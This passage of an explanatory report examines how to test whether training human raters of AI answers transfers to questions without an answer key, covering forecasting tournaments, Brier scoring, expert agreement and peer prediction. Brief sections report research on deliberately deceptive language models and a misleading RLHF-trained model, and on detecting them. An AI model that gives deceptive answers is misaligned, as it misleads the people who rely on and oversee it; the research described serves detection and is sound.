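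The items must also be hard enough to distinguish more accurate raters from less accurate ones. Suppose two raters are 75% and 55% accurate on difficult items, but 98% and 97% accurate on easy ones. On a test of 20 easy items, the better rater scores higher only 34% of the time, they tie 46% of the time, and the worse rater scores higher 20% of the time. On 20 difficult items, the better rater scores higher about 88% of the time.

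Projects can use gold scores to weight raters' votes as well as to select raters. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (Braylan, Marabella and colleagues, 2023) reports that even a few gold labels can improve the combined answer. They help most when each item has few ratings, or when raters are often wrong or share a bias, because agreement among raters is then a poor guide to which of them to trust.

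Ranking the raters correctly isn't always enough to set these weights. If raters make independent errors on two-choice items, the best weight for a rater with accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose three raters are 80%, 60% and 60% accurate on ordinary work. Their weights should be about 1.39, 0.41 and 0.41, which lets the best rater outvote the other two combined. Now suppose they score 90%, 80% and 80% on easy gold items. Their weights become 2.20, 1.39 and 1.39, and the two weaker raters can outvote the best one. The gold scores rank the raters correctly, but the weights based on them lower the accuracy of the combined verdict on ordinary work from 80% to 74%.

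## Can questions that resolve later show whether the skill transfers?

Many of the problems with gold items arise because someone has to know the answers before raters see the questions. Researchers can avoid this by collecting raters' judgments on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, then scoring them once the answers are known. For example, they could ask in March whether Chile's central bank will cut its main interest rate by the end of June, and check in July. The best evidence that training helps with such questions comes from forecasting tournaments, in which people made their own predictions rather than judging an AI's.

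### Sealing judgments until the answer arrives

A test of rater training could work like this:

1. Researchers write questions that will have a definite answer by a set date, and name the source that will settle each one. "Will tensions rise?" would be too vague, because people could still disagree about it afterwards.
2. A language model argues confidently for one answer to each question. The researchers choose the answer by coin toss, because raters could otherwise do well just by trusting the model. On a separate set of questions, the model argues for the answer it considers most likely, as it would in normal use.
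3. The researchers randomly assign raters to an accuracy course on gold items, a sham course of the same length, or no course.
4. Each rater gives a probability that the event will happen, reads the AI's argument, and gives a second probability. The difference shows how far the argument moved them.
5. The researchers lock the ratings and their plan for analysing them in a time-stamped file, so that nobody can change a rating or drop an awkward question later.
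6. After the deadline, someone who hasn't seen the ratings records what happened, and the researchers compare the groups' scores.

If the answer to a question doesn't exist yet, a rater can't find it online or hear it from a colleague, and the model can't have seen it in its training data. All of these are possible when researchers merely hide a known answer. Researchers also don't select these questions by expert agreement, which filters out the hard ones in many gold sets.

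Raters can still look up other people's forecasts, and someone who copies a good public forecast will score well without judging the AI's argument. Researchers can ask raters not to look up forecasts, but this is hard to enforce. They can also record the public forecast when raters answer and check whether trained raters improve on it.

### Scoring a probability

In symbols, the Brier score that Gruetzemacher and colleagues used for football forecasts is

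(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is the outcome, 1 or 0. If a rater gives a probability of 0.9 to something that does not happen, the score is 0.81. A more cautious 0.6 would have cost only 0.36. If the event does happen, the scores are 0.01 and 0.16, so caution has a price too.

Some published scores use a different scale. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a paper from a forecasting project described below, uses Brier's original version, which adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome. This doubles the score for a yes-or-no question, so the mistaken 0.9 would score 1.62.

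Raters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero when p equals q and grows with the distance between them. The second term is due to luck, and no rater can reduce it.

As with the football forecasts, a better average score may reflect only a drop in overconfidence. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, divide the average into three parts:

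average Brier score = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration error.

Outcome variance depends only on how often the events happened. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual rates. The score is outcome variance minus discrimination plus calibration error. For the 1,514 forecasts in the study, all by analysts in one intelligence unit, it was 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074.

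In this invented example, 50 of 100 events happen. Each rater gives a high probability to 50 events and a low one to the other 50.

| Rater | Probabilities given | Events that happened, high group | Events that happened, low group | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% and 10% | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| After, more cautious | 60% and 40% | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
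| After, more discerning | 90% and 10% | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The cautious rater's score improves by 0.09 even though the rater is no better at telling which events will happen. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, which is almost as good. Because a course can easily teach caution, a trial of rater training should separately report discrimination, which is how well raters distinguish events that happen from those that don't.

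### How many outcomes a comparison needs

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening and an AI has argued confidently that it will. An untrained rater gives it 80%, and a trained rater gives it 60%. The trained rater has the probability right, but there is a 60% chance that the event happens and the trained rater gets the worse score, a squared error of 0.16 against the untrained rater's 0.04.

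The trained rater does better in the long run, averaging 0.24 against 0.28. If they judged ten such questions, the trained rater would be ahead 62% of the time. This would rise to 82% with 30 questions and 98% with 100.

For an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, the number of questions needed is roughly

n = (2.8 × s/d)²,

where d is the average difference in score per question and s is the standard deviation of that difference. In this example d is 0.04 and s is about 0.20, which gives about 190 questions. If the untrained rater's probability were 70% instead of 80%, the comparison would need about 750.

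Recruiting more raters can't make up for having few questions. If 500 raters judge the same five questions, their average judgments will be steady, but there will still be only five outcomes to check them against. Outcomes can also share a cause. A surprise election result might settle ten questions about one country's policies, which would then provide little more information than one.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question on the platform's scale, and 93 questions were more than enough to establish that lead. In spring 2026, they led by 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a margin of error of 3.6 points, so either team might have been better. Confirming a true lead of 1.25 points would take about 1,650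 questions, by a rough calculation from that margin.

### The Good Judgment Project

The largest experiments on training people to answer questions without an answer key come from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored the tournaments. Forecasters estimated the probability that events such as a Russian missile test or a no-fly zone over Syria would happen before a certain date. They could choose among 100 to 150 questions a year and update their forecasts until each question closed.

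*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results of an experiment in which the project randomly assigned some forecasters to an online course that took less than an hour. The course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average independent estimates, use statistical models where they could, and watch for common biases. Later versions added advice on politics.

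The scores below use Brier's original version, on which a forecaster who always gave 50% to a yes-or-no question would score 0.50.

| Tournament | Untrained forecasters | Trained forecasters | Score, untrained | Score, trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 152 | 119 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 194 | 205 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 116 | 97 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

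After adjustment for question difficulty, the trained groups led by about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, and all four differences were statistically significant. The significance tests treated the forecasters as a sample but the questions as fixed, so they can't show by themselves that the training would help with other questions. Training helped in four tournaments with different questions, which is better evidence that it would. Another 113 people in the first tournament took a course on thinking through scenarios and did about as well as those who took the course on probability.

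Part of the course resembled rater accuracy training. It included a knowledge test in which participants rated their confidence in their answers and then learned how accurate they had been (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017, *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*). Participants therefore practised on questions with known answers before working on questions whose answers weren't yet known. But the course also taught forecasting methods, so the experiment can't show how much the practice contributed.

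Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts from the first three tournaments. Among people working alone, training reduced average confidence from 64.9% to 63.5%. The outcome they considered most likely happened 60.7% of the time without training and 61.5% with it. Overconfidence fell from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0, but they became only slightly better at picking the right outcome.

This looks similar to the effect of the intelligence analysts' course in Kelly and Mandel's study, which mainly lowered confidence. But a general drop in confidence is too small to explain the better Brier scores. If every forecast had been 4.3 points too confident, reducing the error to 2.0 points would have improved the score by about 0.003 on the tournament's scale, whereas trained forecasters led by 0.02 to 0.05. Some of them may have corrected much larger errors that are hidden in the average, or become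 better at judging which of their predictions were likely to be right. Chang and colleagues cite earlier analyses of the project in which training improved both calibration and resolution.

Trained forecasters also updated their predictions more often, averaging 4.3 forecasts per question in the third tournament, compared with 1.9 for untrained forecasters. More frequent updating seemed to explain part of the benefit of training in the first and third tournaments, though not clearly in the others. Raters who judge each answer only once would lose this part of the benefit, so a sealed test might find a smaller effect than the tournaments did.

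Trained forecasters remained more accurate throughout each tournament, which ran for about nine months, and Moore and colleagues found no sign that the effect on overconfidence faded. However, everyone kept receiving scores as questions closed, which may have helped trained forecasters remember the lessons. People who returned for another year stayed in the same group while the project revised its training course, so the later tournaments don't show how long the effect of a single session lasts.

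Experience alone helped much less than training. Returning forecasters who had no training were no more accurate than untrained newcomers, and calibration was about the same after one, two or three years of forecasting. Raters may similarly need instruction as well as a steady supply of scored judgments.

Chang and colleagues counted only people who had made forecasts on more than 30 questions in a year. If the course led weaker forecasters to drop out, this could have exaggerated its benefit. Moore and colleagues included everyone who had made at least one valid forecast and still found less overconfidence after training, so dropout is unlikely to explain that part of the result. Most participants were highly educated volunteers, and many spent several hours a week on their forecasts for a small payment, so paid raters with ten minutes per answer might gain less.

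These experiments support Irving and Askell's hope that brief training can improve judgment on questions that don't have an answer key yet. They do not test whether people become better at noticing when someone else's argument is misleading.

### Political forecasts with an AI's reasons attached

A test of raters needs AI arguments as well as questions, and some forecasting projects now publish both. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities and reasons from three AI forecasting systems next to forecasts from the Metaculus community. For six events, it also includes expert forecasts. The site records which questions have since been settled or cancelled.

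Researchers could show raters the arguments that AI systems produced for real forecasts on questions that are still open. These would make a more realistic test than arguments written on demand for a side chosen by coin toss. But raters must not see the community's probability, and the set would have to include many more than six events.

### Research results nobody has seen

An experiment's outcome is another kind of answer that arrives later. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 experts in language technology to predict which of two research ideas, such as two ways of bypassing a chatbot's safeguards, would work better on a set of benchmarks. Each of the 45 pairs went to five experts, who took about nine minutes per judgment.

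The experts' majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%. The researchers' system, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the results of 6,000 earlier comparisons, was right on 29, or 64.4%. With only 45 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about seven points, so the experts may have had some skill that the test was too small to detect. The experts also seemed to follow a surface cue, often choosing the more mathematically complex idea when it was the worse one.

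On a larger set of 1,585 pairs, training on past results raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 52% to 77%, so the earlier results must contain patterns that help predict later ones. We don't know whether people could learn those patterns from a few dozen practice items, and the patterns might be useless outside AI research.

Most of the answers already existed in published papers, so this was largely a test with a hidden answer key. The researchers asked the experts whether they had read about the ideas and discarded three judgments from people who knew both. They also tested the system, but not the experts, on 35 ideas whose results had never been published, and it scored 63.6%. To test raters on answers that don't exist yet, researchers could use experiments that a laboratory has planned but not run. An AI would argue that one method will outperform another, and raters would judge the argument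 before the experiment starts.

Replications would work similarly. Before a team repeats a published psychology experiment, raters could read a model's argument that the original result will hold up, then estimate the probability that it will. The team would have to decide in advance what counts as success, such as an effect in the same direction and at least half as large as the original. Otherwise, people could dispute the outcome even after the results came in.

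### Proofs waiting for a check

AI systems now write mathematical proofs faster than people can read them. A proof is right or wrong from the start, but raters may have to judge it before anyone knows which. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

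Suppose raters had estimated each manuscript's chance of being withdrawn by the next day. A rater who gave 0% to all 722 without reading them would have had an average Brier score of 0.004, which is almost perfect. A more careful rater who noticed the sign error, gave the three affected manuscripts 90% and gave all the others 10% would have had a worse score, 0.010. When errors are very rare, the average Brier score mostly rewards low probabilities, so researchers need to report separately how well raters did on the faulty items.

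Withdrawals are also an incomplete answer key. The three manuscripts failed because of the same mistake, so they are little more informative than one outcome. A manuscript that stays online may be correct or may contain an error nobody has found. Researchers could get a better key by choosing manuscripts at random before the ratings begin and having experts check them thoroughly, or by translating the proofs into a form a computer can verify.

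The First Proof project already organises this kind of expert check. For its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), mathematicians submitted problems they had solved but whose solutions they had not published, so the answers existed but outsiders couldn't look them up. Five AI systems attempted ten of the problems in October 2026, and about 30 referees graded the results without knowing which system had produced them.

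The referees scored correctness and exposition separately, which would be useful in a test of raters. If trained raters gave high probabilities to solutions that scored well on exposition but poorly on correctness, they would still be trusting the style. The mix of right and wrong answers can also suit such a test. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model in the previous round got six or seven of the ten problems right. But ten problems per round are far too few for a comparison, and hardly any raters could follow research mathematics.

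### Judging an AI that forecasts as well as professionals

By 2026, the best AI systems were forecasting about as well as professionals. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the Metaculus professionals beat the team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals, though, scored higher than every individual bot.

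Results on another test point the same way, although people disagree about how far they apply. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, a name that originally referred to the top 2% of forecasters in the Good Judgment Project. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the institute's conclusion. It has not found AI systems equal to superforecasters in its client work, though it admits the sample is small. It also cites Metaculus's reports that professionals led "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but not in the spring or summer of 2026.

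A typical rater is probably a worse forecaster than the professionals, so overruling a good AI forecast will often make it less accurate. Suppose the AI's probabilities are typically 10 percentage points from the true chance and the rater's are 20. Replacing the AI's forecast with the rater's then worsens the expected Brier score by 0.2² − 0.1² = 0.03.

Combining the rater's opinion with the AI's may still help. If their errors are independent, the best combination gives the AI four fifths of the weight and the rater one fifth, and it is slightly more accurate than the AI alone. An equal average would be less accurate than the AI alone. But a rater who has read a persuasive AI argument will tend to repeat the AI's mistakes, so their errors will no longer be independent. The rater's first probability, given before reading the argument, may therefore be more useful to a project than the second.

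An experiment on trained raters should include the AI's probability as a benchmark. If trained raters score better than untrained ones but worse than the AI, the training helped, but a project would get better forecasts by using the AI's probability alone. Raters could still help by recognising weak systems. In summer 2026, a team of the ten best bots almost matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

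A strong AI forecaster also makes it easier to cheat on a sealed test. A rater working at home can copy another system's forecast, so a high score may reflect that system's skill rather than the rater's.

### What questions with an answer leave out

Questions that will resolve differ from questions that never will, because people have to select or write them with resolution in mind. For the Good Judgment tournaments, IARPA chose questions with clear criteria, most of which would be settled within a year, and avoided events with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. Most people would also need to ask an AI other kinds of questions, such as whether a reform caused a fall in crime, which may have a true answer but no date on which anyone will find out.

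Even predictions about the future often have no clear outcome when they were not written to be scored. About 20% of the numerical forecasts that Mandel and Barnes collected had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the analysts had not defined the event precisely enough. The main analysis excluded these forecasts. When the researchers included them with estimated outcomes, the average Brier score worsened from 0.074 to 0.090, which is still good, but estimated outcomes can't show whether the analysts were right about the ambiguous forecasts.

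Forecasting may also take different skills from judging questions that never resolve. A forecaster can do well by looking up how often similar events have happened, but this is less helpful to a rater who has to decide whether a legal argument follows from a statute. Training that improves forecasts might therefore do nothing for the rater's other work, and a rater might get better at checking arguments without becoming a better forecaster. Delayed questions can show that a skill works without an answer key, but researchers need to test separately whether it works on questions that never resolve.

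Most questions that resolve in time for a study also have short horizons. The Good Judgment questions stayed open for an average of 114 days, and Good Judgment criticizes the Metaculus tournament questions as "by definition short-term". Evidence on whether accuracy declines with longer horizons is mixed. Mandel and Barnes found that forecasts for the next six months and forecasts for up to about a year did not differ in discrimination. Moore and colleagues describe an older study in which political experts were more than 20 points overconfident about long-term outcomes in their own field, while people forecasting short-term outcomes outside their field were only about 3 points overconfident. The two groups also differed in expertise, so the horizon may not explain the whole gap.

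A much larger study covered about one million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms, with horizons from hours to years. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Individual errors can cancel out in collective forecasts like these, so they are weak evidence about a single rater.

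Researchers can check whether the benefit of training declines over longer horizons by including questions in their own experiment that resolve after one month, six months and two years. Suppose trained raters lead by 0.04 on the one-month questions, 0.02 on the six-month ones and nothing on the two-year ones. That decline would be a reason not to expect any benefit on a question about 2050. A steady lead over two years would be more encouraging, but it could not show that the lead would last for decades.

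Another problem with longer horizons is that AI systems change while the researchers wait. A study that collected arguments from bots in spring 2025 would have used systems far behind professional forecasters, but the best bots had almost caught up by the time its one-year questions resolved. Raters who could spot the flaws in the 2025 arguments might not be able to do so with the newer bots' arguments.

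Researchers can reduce this problem by adding new questions and arguments from current models every month, with newly trained raters in each round. They would get early results from the short questions and could see whether the benefit of training shrinks as the models improve. The long questions would still be about old models when they resolved. Developers who need to know whether training works on today's model must rely mainly on questions that resolve within weeks, which are the least similar to questions that never resolve.

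## How can transfer be tested when no answer will ever arrive?

Researchers can score a forecast once the outcome is known, but they will never learn how many people stood in the Roman Forum at noon on the day Caesar died. To test raters on questions like that, researchers have to measure something other than correctness and assume that it correlates with correctness. That assumption often fails when raters are confident but wrong.

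### Hiding the key from raters

The most direct substitute is a question that experts can answer but raters can't. Raters who can't find the answer are in much the same position as they would be with a question nobody can answer, but researchers can still score them. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains AI-written solutions to hard problems, with experts' notes on the errors. Its medical part uses only questions whose answers did not appear on the first page of Google results.

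*UQ* (2025), a benchmark of unsolved questions, applies the same idea to automatic checkers of AI answers. Nobody can score the checkers on unsolved questions, so the researchers compared them on a hard exam that resembles the unsolved set but has known answers.

Questions with a hidden key may differ from questions with no key in the kinds of errors raters need to catch. A test set has a reliable key only if experts can recognise its wrong answers, whereas the errors on questions with no key may include some that nobody knows how to recognise. A good score on hidden keys therefore shows that a rater can judge answers accurately without seeing the key, but not that the rater can catch errors that experts miss.

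Researchers can also plant an error in the answer to a question that has no answer key. An AI's essay on why the Roman Empire fell has no key, but a researcher who changes the date of a battle knows that the new date is wrong. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a similar test, in which 12 experts could see an AI's scores while they scored teaching videos. The researchers had changed 26 of the AI's scores by at least two points, in ways that a careful viewer could detect from the video. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. Such a test measures only how well people catch the kinds of error that researchers think to plant.

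### Experts with more time

Without a key, researchers can ask specialists to spend half an hour on a question that raters judge in five minutes, then count how often the raters agree with the specialists. But specialists can be wrong even when they have plenty of time. In *FindTheFlaws*, two clinicians answered each of 319 multiple-choice medical questions after reading GPT-4's answer and searching online for as long as they liked. They spent a median of 29 minutes per question. Individual clinicians matched the official key on 51% to 59% of questions, and on 97 questions neither clinician matched it.

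These questions were unusually likely to cause disagreement. The researchers had mostly chosen ones where GPT-4's answer differed from the key, which would also favour questions where the key was wrong. Most of the clinicians worked in the UK, while the key followed US practice.

GPT-4's answers may also have swayed the one clinician who worked on all 319 questions. This clinician agreed with GPT-4 on 69% of the first 149. The researchers then revealed that the model did badly on this set. On the rest, the clinician's agreement with GPT-4 fell to 58%, while agreement with the key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians' answers showed no such change. Specialists who supply a key should therefore answer before they see the AI's answers.

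Suppose a rater can call each answer right or wrong, the experts' verdict is correct with probability e, the rater's is correct with probability r, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = re + (1 − r)(1 − e).

*How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula to show that each point of accuracy a rater gains changes agreement by 2e − 1 points. If the experts are right 90% of the time, a five-point gain in accuracy raises agreement by four points. If they are right 75% of the time, it raises agreement by only 2.5 points, and a study would need about four times as many judgments to detect the gain. If the experts are usually wrong, agreement falls as the rater improves.

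### Agreement among raters

Researchers who have no experts can measure how often raters agree with one another. Kurvers and colleagues tested whether agreement tracks accuracy, using four sets of judgments with known answers. Among 101 radiologists reading mammograms, the correlation between accuracy and average agreement with colleagues was 0.56. It was 0.83 or 0.84 for dermatologists, forecasters from the Good Judgment Project, and people guessing which of two cities was larger. Accurate people tended to agree because they reached the same right answers, while less accurate people made different mistakes.

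In all four groups, the average person was right well over half the time, but on the cases where most people were wrong, high agreement no longer went with high accuracy. Confident errors could easily be cases of this kind. If a rater's colleagues are right only 37.5% of the time, like the people who saw wrong AI answers on law, medicine and Lojban, 2e − 1 is −0.25, so a rater who becomes ten points more accurate will agree with them 2.5 points less often. Researchers who used agreement to measure the effect of training would conclude that the training had made the rater worse.

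### Consistency

Researchers can also test a rater's consistency by rewording a question, or by asking two questions whose answers constrain each other. Suppose a rater accepts an AI's claim that a reform caused most of a fall in crime, then accepts another claim that crime would have fallen just as far without the reform. At least one of those verdicts is wrong, even if nobody ever learns which. If a rater contradicts themselves on 20% of such pairs, at least 10% of their verdicts are wrong.

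*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies similar logic to two judges who assess the same answers. In one example, GPT-4 and a panel of researchers compared 25 pairs of AI answers, each time choosing one answer or declaring a tie. They disagreed on nine pairs, so at least nine of their 50 verdicts were wrong, and their average accuracy was at most 82%.

This upper limit was much too high. The two judges matched the majority vote of human experts on 14 and 15 of the 25 pairs, an average of 58%. Their disagreements revealed some of their errors, but both judges must also have been wrong on at least two of the 16 pairs where they agreed.

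Neither agreement nor consistency can expose an error that every rater shares. Suppose ten raters all accept the claim about the reform, however the question is worded. The researchers will record ten acceptances whether the claim is true or false, so the verdicts alone cannot show which it is. The same limit applies to majority voting among an AI's own attempts, which *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) lists among the usual substitutes for an answer key in research mathematics.

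Training can make these measures more misleading. If trainees have all learned to flag precise figures, they will agree with one another every time and never contradict themselves, even if precise figures are unrelated to the errors.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores a rater's verdict by how much it helps predict another rater's. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) illustrates this with reviewers of journal papers, and the numbers in its example also apply to raters.

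Suppose 20% of an AI's answers are wrong, and raters flag 40% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. They then flag 16% of all answers. If a rater called Ana flags an answer, the chance that it is wrong rises from 20% to 50%, and the chance that a second rater, Ben, also flags it rises from 16% to 25%. If Ana accepts the answer, the chance that Ben flags it falls to about 14%. One way to calculate Ana's score is

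ln(probability of Ben's verdict, given Ana's / probability of Ben's verdict without it).

| | Ben flags the answer | Ben accepts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ana flags the answer | 0.45 | −0.11 |
| Ana accepts the answer | −0.11 | 0.02 |

If Ana thinks an answer is wrong, she can expect to score about 0.03 by flagging it and −0.01 by accepting it. If she thinks it is right, she can expect about 0.001 by accepting it and −0.03 by flagging it. In both cases, her expected score is higher if she reports what she thinks, even though nobody has checked the answer.

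But this only holds if Ben is honest too. Suppose both raters ignore the content and flag every answer that contains a precise figure, which is 16% of answers. Their verdicts always match, and Ana's average score is 0.09, about 17 times what honest raters score. Raters can also score lower because they know more than their colleagues. In Lehmann's example, people label pictures and earn money when their labels match. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx earns more by writing "lynx", because few others will know the exact species. A newly trained rater who catches an error that everyone else misses could lose points in the same way.

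Results with people are mixed. In one experiment that Lehmann reviews, online workers played a simple peer prediction game and soon coordinated on false reports that paid better. Workers with fixed pay were more truthful. However, the game had many rounds, which made coordination easy, and telling the truth took no effort, which favoured fixed pay.

A related method, rewarding people for predicting superforecasters' forecasts, did better in a trial with 1,284 participants. People rewarded this way were more accurate than those without such a reward, and about as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the actual outcomes. However, they may have assumed that superforecasters were usually close to the truth, and a project without a trusted group of judges would have no comparable forecasts for its raters to predict.

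Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too sparse and weak to recommend these methods for practical use. They may be better suited to detecting raters who don't do the work. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025), for example, adapts peer prediction to catch workers who copy a language model's answers, though raters who are honest and diligent can still be wrong.

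### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. A model called the expert estimates how probable one model's answer (the target) is, then estimates it again after reading another model's answer (the source). The source's score is

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

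The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over answers with low ones, and it regained most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, compared with Llama's eight billion. Training on an AI judge's direct verdicts worked less well, even when the judge had seven billion parameters. Peer prediction also helped identify the misleading model that Wen and colleagues had produced with RLHF.

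The method's success depended heavily on the subject. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The poor result in the humanities is a serious weakness because many questions in that subject have no answer key.

The choice of expert mattered too. With a half-billion-parameter expert, peer prediction tracked the correctness of individual answers better than a consistency method did. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones under peer prediction, and the consistency method did better.

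In one test with four models, peer prediction also scored deceptive answers above honest ones once at least half of the models were deceptive, although honest answers sometimes still scored higher with a smaller expert. Raters who confidently share an honest mistake would support one another's answers in the same way. The experiments involved only language models, so they don't show whether peer prediction can measure skill in trained human raters.

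### Asking raters to find the flaw

To score raters' explanations of what is wrong with an answer, researchers need examples with known errors. The shorter version of the paper (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes five datasets that provide them.

| Dataset | Contents | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions, with clinicians' comments | 319 |
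| GPQA Diamond Plus | Correct solutions to advanced science questions, and subtly flawed ones that experts wrote or revised | 396 |
| Modified TheoremQA | Correct and deliberately corrupted solutions to problems in subjects such as mathematics and physics | 190 |
| Python650 | Arguments that a program is correct or faulty, with experts' comments | 1,296 |
| CELS | Arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, with experts' notes on each sentence | 452 |

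Finding the exact flaw was hard even for experts. One clinician identified the recorded problem in 34% of flawed medical solutions. When programming arguments reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons, human experts found the recorded flaw only 26% of the time, and the best AI model found it 40% of the time. Some answers counted as failures may have been valid objections that the original expert had not made. In CELS, disagreement between reviewers left about 18% of sentences without a clear verdict.

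A rater who rejects a wrong answer for the wrong reason should not get credit for skill. Suppose the AI answers 99% to the disease-test question, and a rater rejects it because "no medical test is 99% accurate". The verdict is right, but the reason has nothing to do with the error. The rater would also reject the correct answer of 9%, because it assumes the same test accuracy.

Scores for finding flaws can show when raters reject more wrong answers without getting better at identifying what is wrong with them. Suppose training raises the share of wrong answers a rater rejects from 50% to 65%, but the rater identifies the real flaw in 30% of wrong answers both before and after. The extra rejections may come from suspicion or a surface cue, and there is no reason to expect them to carry over to other questions.

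This measure can work without an answer key because people can often confirm a flaw without knowing the right answer. Suppose an AI estimates the crowd in the Forum by multiplying 10,000 square metres by two people per square metre, and gets 2,000. Anyone can see the multiplication is wrong, even though nobody knows how many people were there.

A valid objection shows that an argument is unsound, but its conclusion may still be true. For example, four of the deliberately corrupted TheoremQA solutions reached the right answer by accident. Researchers also can't tell whether a rater was right to accept an answer in which nobody has found a flaw, so they can't measure false alarms properly. Flaw-finding is therefore best for testing whether raters can check the parts of an answer that someone can verify.

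### An experiment that measures transfer

Researchers could measure transfer directly by randomly assigning raters to five groups and giving every group the same tests. The tests would use questions with answer keys that raters can't see, plus some questions whose answers arrive later.

| Group | What the raters do before the tests |
|---|---|
| No training | Nothing |
| Practice without feedback | Judge 60 medical answers without learning which verdicts were right |
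| Suspicion only | Take an equally long course that warns them about AI errors but doesn't teach them how to find any |
| Accuracy training in one subject | Judge 60 medical answers, and see the correct verdict and the flaw after each one |
| Accuracy training in several subjects | Do the same with 15 answers each from medicine, chemistry, tax and programming |

Each of the last four tests differs from the first in one main way, so that researchers can tell which change reduces accuracy.

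| Test | What differs from the practice items |
|---|---|
| New medical answers | Only the questions |
| Answers about contract law | The subject |
| Harder medical answers | The difficulty |
| Medical answers from an unseen model | The style and typical errors |
| Predictions about drug approvals | Nobody knows the answer yet |

For the first four tests, researchers would prepare a right and a wrong answer to each question and randomly choose which one each rater sees. The same model would write both answers, and the wrong ones would contain natural errors where possible. Lim and colleagues used a similar rotation in their study of reasoning formats, so that participants saw each format both with and without errors. In the drug-approval test, an AI would argue for or against approval, and raters would estimate the probability of approval. Researchers would score these estimates once the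 regulator decides.

Raters would mark each answer in the first four tests as right or wrong and point out the flaw in any answer they reject. For each group, the researchers would report the share of wrong answers rejected, the share of right answers rejected, and the share of wrong answers where the rater found the real flaw.

The most important comparison is between accuracy training and the suspicion-only course. If the group trained on medicine leads the suspicion-only group by six points on new medical answers and by three points on contract law, the transfer ratio is 3/6, or 0.5. A group that practices without feedback shows how much people improve through repetition.

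The group trained in several subjects may do worse on medicine, since it has seen only 15 medical answers. If it still does better on contract law, the variety of subjects has probably helped raters learn something more general.

### How many raters the experiment needs

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 65% accuracy, using the usual 5% significance level. If every judgment were independent, each group would need

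n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.70 − 0.65)² ≈ 1,370 judgments.

But judgments by the same person are not independent, because some raters are better than others. The intraclass correlation measures how similar one rater's results are from question to question. With a correlation of 0.05 and 20 judgments per rater, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95.

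Each group then needs about 2,670 judgments per test, or 134 raters making 20 judgments each. The five groups together need 670 raters, who would make 67,000 judgments across the five tests. Asking for 40 judgments per test would double each rater's work but reduce each group only to about 101 raters.

A study with 134 raters per group is large enough to detect a five-point difference on one test. If training raises accuracy by five points on medicine and half of that gain carries over to law, the difference on law will be only 2.5 points. Researchers would need about 550 raters per group to have the same chance of detecting it. With 134, a non-significant result on contract law would not rule out useful partial transfer.

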